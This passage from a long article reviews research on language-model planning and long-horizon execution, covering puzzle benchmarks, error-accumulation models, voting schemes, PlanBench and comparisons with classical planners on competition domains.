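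The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and share a memory of the moves so far. This worked even worse, failing from four disks onwards. In most runs the models made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal, which suggests that they could apply the rules but failed to keep track of the plan.

### Why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty

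Shojaee and colleagues describe the difficulty of each puzzle by the number of moves it needs. Across puzzles, this number predicts success badly:

| Puzzle | Moves | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, three pairs, boat for two | 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | failed |
| Hanoi, five disks | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | solved nearly every time |
| Hanoi, seven disks | 127 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | solved just under 80% |
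| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for four | 197 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | solved reliably |
| Hanoi, eight disks | 255 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | solved almost never |

The puzzle with 100 pairs is almost trivial with a boat that holds four. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Since every actor always travels with their own agent, no crossing can break the rule. The plan takes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings and requires no search.

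A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg further in a fixed direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Lawsen therefore gives the puzzle a branching factor of 1, meaning one option per move. But this holds only for a player who follows the rule, because most positions allow three legal moves. A model that fails to retrieve the rule or track its place in the solution has to search for the next move.

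In Checker Jumping, by contrast, pieces can't move backwards, so one wrong choice can make the goal unreachable. In River Crossing, the solver has to undo apparent progress. The number of moves mainly measures how much a model has to execute, not how many attractive wrong choices there are or how long their consequences take to appear. Length and difficulty were also mismatched in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where models solved a 63-action delivery task but not a six-action hospital task.

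Even within one puzzle, size can be a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, the most pairs that can cross with a boat that size. The larger puzzles were easier because they came with a larger boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say instead that larger groups with the same boat have more solutions, but by their own condition for solvability, those puzzles have no solution.

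The wording of the goal matters too. Lawsen quotes the original Blocks World prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid plan. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves. A model that followed the original wording may have spent effort looking for a shortest plan, even though it would have scored no higher than any other valid plan.

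### How Marcus and Chan interpret the results

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data but break down outside that range, and he regards the Apple results as support for this argument. He finds it embarrassing that models fail at a puzzle that an AI program solved in 1957 and for which solution code is widely available. He warns that success with four disks can mislead users into thinking that a model has found a general solution.

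Marcus also concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks too, which weakens the argument. He answers that people invented computers to be reliable at such tasks, and that artificial general intelligence should combine this reliability with human adaptability. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that their argument rested on the models' reasoning, which Mirzadeh called "not logical and intelligent", and on the models' failure to benefit from a supplied algorithm. It did not depend on a comparison with people.

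Chan accepts that language models may be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand without error, but denies that this shows an inability to reason. People also rely on rules of thumb, and a person asked for 1,023 Hanoi moves would sensibly write a program. Chan argues that it makes more sense to ask how well a model's methods carry over to tasks that matter, and to judge the whole system, including any tools it can use.

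The two disagree more about what counts as reasoning than about the experiment. Marcus's more modest conclusion, that language models are no substitute for a conventional algorithm on well-specified problems, fits the evidence for these models. That evidence does not establish a fundamental barrier, because the experiment does not separate failures to find a plan, failures to carry one out and cases where the model declines to try.

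### Results from newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%.

They argue that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden fall in accuracy suggests pattern matching. But as with the block towers, occasional errors could also explain the fall, especially in the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. They also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point.

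Giving up early explains less of the failure in some newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning length also doesn't drop in every model. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on standard Blocksworld tasks and that its thinking tokens rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In its traces, the model listed which blocks it had to remove first and then dealt with them in order.

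## Carrying out a long plan that is already given

When the Apple researchers supplied an algorithm, the models still had to work out each move from it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed planning from the test altogether. The models only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them usually made a mistake within 15 turns. Failing to complete a long plan is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can't plan.

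### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model receives one or more of these words and replies with the new total. The words are the plan because they determine what the model looks up next. The first two turns below come from the paper's example, and the third continues it with values from the same dictionary.

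| Turn | Words | Values | Calculation | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 0 + 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −64, −32 | 57 − 64 − 32 | −39 |
| 3 | adult, fault | 84, −19 | −39 + 84 − 19 | 26 |

Sinha and colleagues' main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Qwen3 32B stayed accurate for the most turns, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

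The researchers then tested the parts separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to add each one to their last total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number. This supports the objection to Stechly and colleagues' check of 118 small calculations, which tested each operation only in isolation.

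### From accuracy per step to length of task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes *H* steps without an error with probability *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which its success rate falls to *s*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

*p*ᴴ = *s*, so *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
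|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. This is the "illusion" in the paper's title: progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing quickly. (METR's time horizon is a different measure, in hours of human work.)

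Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their data contradict its first assumption, that accuracy per turn stays constant. A constant accuracy of 95.5% would give a horizon of 15 turns, but Qwen3 32B began close to 100%, so its accuracy on individual turns must have fallen, as the measurements confirm.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits the data badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with the rule supplied. In their account, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the level of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which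 the output can go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with a constant error rate when both give 50% at a length of 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, results stay near-perfect for a long stretch and then drop steeply, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. This explains part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop between seven and eight disks. With accumulating noise, the formula predicts about 33% success on eight disks, about half of what it predicts with a constant error rate. Claude solved almost none, so some other cause, such as giving up, must have contributed.

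The good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because any error rate that rises with length would produce a similar curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula worked once the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been switching methods between lengths.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

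Accuracy per turn could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each reply on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so one old mistake did not automatically make every later reply wrong.

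When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, because of length alone. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But all these models, including the largest, made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong replies. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so it tends to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

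Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. The software also removed their reasoning about earlier turns from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier replies. This suggests that they added up all the words again, which avoids old mistakes but takes more work each turn.

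Prompted CoT did not have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models still made more mistakes after a history with errors, although this was harder to test because the researchers had to invent flawed reasoning for each planted error. Asking models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. This works because the task needs only the last total, but many plans depend on much earlier events.

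*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined how a single wrong value persists. Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records and numbered its replies. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the history, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Placing a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in every run.

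Reminders and edited histories are enough when the task exists only as text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the self-conditioning experiments had no environment, so they could not separate the record of a mistake from its consequences. If a robot has put a block in the wrong place, the block is still there after the record is deleted.

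Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published failures of agents. They estimated that about 48% of failures in the household tasks of ALFWorld resembled it, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 20% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. These labels are subjective, since an agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its own history or may have no better plan.

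### How many steps in one turn

In another test, each model received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
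| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

No model that answered directly managed more than six steps. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's to one in 1,900. Sinha and colleagues published these results in 2025, so the scores reflect the models available then, not the current limit.

A network could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, without written steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplication of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two, and reasoning again helped a great deal. The evidence that written steps raise accuracy in execution is very strong.

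In a later experiment, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a fixed-length code by mixing four numbers over 64 rounds. Guessing can't shorten this calculation. Ordinary programs did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy the numbers correctly from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, it would succeed only 0.99¹⁹⁶ ≈ 14% of the time. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct.

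Another 71 runs with that provider never produced a code, although some were unfinished development runs. Many stopped within the first 24 calls. Success also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text. The cause was probably an unfamiliar format rather than missing information, because moving exactly the same reasoning into the model's visible replies didn't help. The result therefore may not conflict with the running-sum test, where models did well without their old reasoning.

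Some of the errors were not random. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47. A formula that assumes errors at each step are independent cannot account for this.

### A million moves without an error

Reliable execution does not require a reliable model if something catches the mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, in a system that works as follows:

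1. Each call asks for one move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, but no other history.
2. The model replies with the move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. The system repeats the call until one reply has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call.

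The rule alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move of another disk. The previous move shows which half of the rule applies. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had left out the previous move, which may be one reason their model failed at about eight disks.

Voting changes the horizon formula by replacing the accuracy of one reply with the accuracy of a vote. Assume the worst case, in which every wrong reply is the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct reply *k* ahead, and swap correct and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong reply *k* ahead. The original has *k* more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that the correct reply wins is therefore

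*P* = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

and the horizon becomes ln(*s*) / ln(*P*). These are the approximate numbers of steps at 50% success:

| Required lead | 99% per reply | 99.9% per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 69 | 693 |
| 2 | 6,800 | 692,000 |
| 3 | 673,000 | 691 million |
| 4 | 67 million | 690 billion |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the horizon by *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 99 in the first column and 999 in the second, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. When 99.9% of replies are correct, the model solves a million-move puzzle about 35% of the time with a lead of two and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three.

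Voting depends on each call covering only one move. If a call covered 1,000 moves, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get the whole block right only 37% of the time, and the wrong blocks would differ from one another in many ways. The number of calls needed to reach a decision grows exponentially with the length of the block. Short calls also prevent self-conditioning, because the prompt contains no list of the model's earlier replies.

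The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. This was nearly true for the Tower of Hanoi. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Discarding bad replies helped keep the mistakes independent. The error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 when replies exceeded about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, identified three different moves as the only legal one, and kept contradicting itself until it reached the token limit.

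One step took 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model mistook the large disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top. The correct reply won in the end, but the whole run would have failed if there had been a few steps on which the model usually made the same mistake.

The experiment shows that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system. It doesn't test the model's ability to plan, because the researchers supplied the rule for every move and the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish "insights" from "execution", and leave insights largely to future work.

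### Steps on which voting fails

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied single-move calls and voting to Checker Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, again giving the model the strategy in the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, completed the whole puzzle. "Lookahead" is their own method.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One reply per move | Voting | Lookahead |
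|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. The length of the solution alone cannot explain this pattern. The model was almost perfect on most moves, but on a few it gave the same wrong reply more than half the time. On those moves *p*, the probability of a correct reply, is below one half, so adding votes makes the wrong reply more likely to win.

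In Checker Jumping, most errors by OpenAI's o4-mini came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. It tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors mostly came from choosing the wrong move. Writing the board differently might therefore prevent many of the Checker Jumping failures, although Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

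When the votes on a move disagree, their lookahead method asks the model for eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before, and then counts the votes for the disputed move. This works because a model may get a difficult move right if it starts from an easier position. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The benefit of a short history of correct moves can thus be as large as the harm from a history of mistakes. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, lookahead raised success from 0% to 76%, but used almost five times as many tokens as voting.

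### Reading a failed long plan

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple experiment already had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. This is plausible for that puzzle but much less plausible for River Crossing, where Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth crossing and no familiar rule determines the next move.

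The best way to test whether a failure comes from planning or execution is to give the model the same tasks with and without a finished plan. Suppose it completes 60% of them with the plan and 15% without. Execution can't explain the difference, so the model is often failing to find a plan. If it completes 15% either way, we can learn almost nothing about its planning from the failures. Most experiments that reported a collapse on long tasks did not include this comparison, and their results fit either explanation.

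The two abilities are also hard to separate inside a reasoning trace. A model searching for a plan has to track every position it tries, including the dead ends, so finding a ten-action plan may take hundreds of correct steps. Unreliable execution can therefore prevent a model from finding a plan.

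## Language models against classical planners

A classical planner tracks the state exactly, so when it fails, its search has usually run out of time or memory. A language model has to both find the actions and write them down without error, so comparing it with a planner on the same tasks tests both abilities together. Until 2024, models did far worse than planners on tasks with three to five blocks. By 2026 the best model matched competition-winning planners overall on much larger tasks, though it did far better in some domains and far worse in others.

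### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

In 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues developed PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. To track progress, they gave new models the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, which have 3 to 5 blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. They also made Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the tasks by changing the names but keeps the same rules. The table shows how many of the 600 tasks each model had solved by September 2024, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

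| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| o1-mini | 340 | – | 115 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | – | 317 | 247 |

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each. Before o1, no model solved more than 63% of the ordinary tasks or 5% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were retrieving similar material from their training data rather than planning.

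Researchers call this kind of disguise obfuscation. With random strings for names, the stacking action from the three-block example might look like this:

```
(:action qzr
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (vbn ?x) (lkt ?y))
  :effect (and (wsd ?x ?y) (lkt ?x) (ppe)
               (not (vbn ?x)) (not (lkt ?y))))
```

A classical planner works just as well on this disguised version of Blocksworld, because it doesn't use the meanings of names. People would probably find the disguised version harder, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that a model can't reason, though a fall to almost zero is harder to explain this way. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, but it still solved only 10% of the disguised tasks. Models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary tasks,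 so it seems to have failed to combine the two skills.

Renaming even some of the symbols in a planning task can make a language model plan worse. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the symbols in Blocksworld tasks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all were replaced. The model attempted every task but wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions. Since the renaming left every possible plan unchanged, the difference must come from the names.

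Training could raise scores on ordinary Blocksworld even before reasoning models appeared. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small version of Gemini 1.0 on shortest plans from Fast Downward. The model then solved 96% of new tasks with 3 to 7 blocks, but only 67% of those in a set with 8 to 20. Putting more examples in the prompt helped less: Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 35% with one example to about 48% with 40, after which its score levelled off or fell.

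### What o1 changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on PlanBench. The model solved 98% of the ordinary tasks and 53% of the Mystery tasks. The Mystery names were already public and might have been in its training data, so the researchers wrote a new version that replaced them with random strings. The model solved 37% of those tasks, while earlier models had solved none.

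It did much worse on larger tasks. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, it solved 24%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. A limit on its reasoning may have caused part of this drop. The number of reasoning tokens rose with plan length at first but then levelled off, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it.

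The improvement raised the price of 100 tasks from $1.80 with GPT-4 to $42.12 with o1-preview, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds for an ordinary task and 111 seconds for one with random names. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in a follow-up study that a cheaper model with an external checker could sometimes match o1 for less money.

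### The 360 competition tasks

PlanBench's 600 tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 much larger tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. The tasks were new, although the domains were public.

Each model made one attempt per task, without tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task on a single processor core. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

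| System | Standard names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Progress between generations is clear, with GPT-4.1 solving 20 tasks and GPT-5 solving 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is much less certain. Judging by the scores in each domain, there were at least 79 tasks that only one of the two solved. In the case most favourable to Gemini, it solved 45 of those and Scorpion Maidu solved 34. Tossing a fair coin 79 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

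The planners also have different strengths. Running all three on every task would have solved at least 253, more than any model did. This would triple the planners' computing time, but they would still need far less computing power than a large language model.

### Domains where the models win and lose

The next table gives the results by domain. "Best planner" is the highest score out of 45 that any of the three planners achieved in that domain.

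| Domain | Best planner | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 38 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack | 31 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |

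The models did best in Spanner, where someone collects spanners and then tightens nuts at a gate, and in Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children, some with allergies. Corrêa and colleagues point out that plans in these domains repeat the same pattern of actions.

Spanner is also unusually hard for many planners. To decide where to search first, they often estimate the remaining distance to the goal by ignoring all delete effects. This usually works well. Debnath and colleagues found that one such estimate ranked tasks from three domains almost exactly by the length of their shortest plans. But in Spanner each spanner works only once, and the person can't walk back for another. The estimate treats a used spanner as still usable, so one seems enough for every nut. A language model that reads the rules can plan to pick up every spanner on the way.

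In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. Plans there are also repetitive, since carrying one passenger after another always works, but Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 tasks, while all three planners solved every one. Because finding a plan is easy, the model's failures were probably mostly errors in carrying out a very long one. Tasks had up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions. Plans in Rovers are nearly as long but follow no such simple pattern. Several vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data, and Gemini solved fewer than half as many tasks as the best planner.

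Gemini's lead in Blocksworld needs a different explanation, because the model often solved tasks by unstacking all the blocks and rebuilding. A short program using this method could solve all 45 tasks, whereas the planners are general programs that have to find a solution through search. Gemini's lead is an advantage for a user who needs a plan, but it is weak evidence that the model searches better than a planner.

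### Recognising a domain behind random names

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks with random names, a drop of 6%. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Gemini might have done well because it recognised the planning domains despite the random names. Corrêa and colleagues checked its reasoning traces and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. For example, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

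If Gemini's results depended on recognition, it should have lost much more in the domains it did not identify. It lost about the same amount in both groups:

| Domains | Standard names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four it recognised | 104 | 97 | −7 |
| The four it did not | 141 | 134 | −7 |

This is good evidence that Gemini can plan from unfamiliar symbols. It isn't conclusive, because reasoning traces often leave out things that influenced the answer, so the model may have recognised a domain without writing its name. Chance also affected the results for individual domains. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the real ones, and the older Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks that way.

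GPT-5, by contrast, lost 30 of the 73 tasks it had solved in the domains that Gemini recognised, and 23 of the 132 it had solved in the others. Sokoban and Blocksworld are famous, so GPT-5 may have relied more on prior knowledge of them, which it could no longer recall from their names. We can't tell from Gemini's traces whether GPT-5 also recognised these domains.

### Plan length, tokens and energy

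The models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 actions, including a 1,729-action plan by GPT-5 in Miconic. If its errors were independent and uncorrected, a model would need about 99.96% accuracy per action to produce a valid plan of that length half the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on tasks with random names, and on some it reached its 65,536-token limit. The extra reasoning therefore seems to have partly made up for the lack of meaningful names, and a higher limit might have further reduced the drop in performance.

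The researchers estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, though they didn't measure it. A planner typically finishes within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory to run.

Language models may sometimes find shorter plans than a fast planner. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* found that Gemini 3 often reached the shortest possible plan in Blocksworld, while LAMA accepted longer plans as the tasks grew. The study also disguised the tasks as changes to an abstract network of points. On harder tasks, LAMA hit a sharp limit, whereas Gemini 3 succeeded only some of the time. Some other planners guarantee a shortest plan when they finish, which no language model does.

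### Older competition problems

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about language models. It compared nine models with Fast Downward on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The table shows how many problems the planner and the two best models solved.

| Domain | Problems | Fast Downward | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | o1 |
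|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Blocks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite | 20 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Barman | 14 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Tidybot | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 93 | 91 | 59 | 59 |

One reason the results differ is that both models came out roughly a year before Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another is that the tasks differ in size. Fast Downward, run with LAMA's settings, solved 98% of the problems here, while LAMA solved only 57% of the 360 new tasks. The new tasks were often too large for a planner to search in the time allowed, which favors a model that spots a simple pattern. On problems small enough for the planner to solve, a model can at best match it.

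The choice of domains also mattered. Elevator is the same lift domain as Miconic, but Fast Downward's plans averaged only 10 actions, and most models solved every problem. The newer study's eight domains did not include Barman or Tidybot. In Barman, a robot mixes drinks and must track which glasses are clean and what it is holding. In Tidybot, robots with a limited reach clear up objects that block one another.

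The failures in Tidybot are more likely to come from interactions between objects than from plan length. The planner's solutions averaged 40 actions in both Tidybot and Satellite, and Claude solved 17 of 20 problems in Satellite. The Tidybot problems had been public for over a decade, but the models' training still did not help them enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong overall result could depend partly on which eight domains the researchers chose, so its results on Barman and Tidybot would be useful to know.

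### Sokoban in a corridor

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them back. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced the game to a corridor with one box. In this example, @ is the player, $ the box and the dot the goal:

```
#######
#@ $ .#
#######
```

The solution is to move right three times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the researchers also rotated each one to point in the other three directions. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on the longest corridors.

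Monti and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit on planning ahead. Their own analysis supports the simpler explanation that the models miscounted the squares. If a model had an independent 3% chance of miscounting at each square, it would get 47% of 25-square corridors right, but only 10% of 75-square ones. This doesn't explain a peak in GPT-5-mini's accuracy at 50 squares.

A further test supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The PDDL had syntax errors in just seven of 320 runs. More often it was well formed but described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong task. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a new line.

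The corridor task mainly tests whether a model can read a long row of identical characters. In PDDL, every square has its own name and the file lists which ones are adjacent, so a model doesn't need to count squares. This difference helps explain how newer models can write valid plans of hundreds of actions while smaller or older ones fail in a corridor. The corridor task is still a reason for caution when giving a model a map as text.

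Monti and colleagues found that the models' reasoning grew steadily longer with the corridor. They did not see the models give up on long tasks, as some models had in the Tower of Hanoi. On longer corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Some of the failures might look different with another limit, though the loops would probably have continued.

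### Tests of later models

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal have since updated their 2025 study, *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, with plans that newer models generated between June and September 2026. They used PlanBench prompts and five sets of 100 problems. The problems are small, with shortest plans averaging 9.5 actions. The table shows the share of valid plans in two of the sets.

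| Tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | PDDL, one example | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | English, one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | English, CoT | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | PDDL, one example | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| Satellite | English, one example | 33% | 34% | 15% |
| Satellite | English, CoT | 27% | 11% | 25% |

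Armony and colleagues conclude that models are still far less reliable than planners and show no clear sign of tracking the state. Over half of all invalid plans broke a rule with the first action. But this figure combines the leading models with small ones such as Qwen3 8B, and includes the zero scores for Blocksworld in English.

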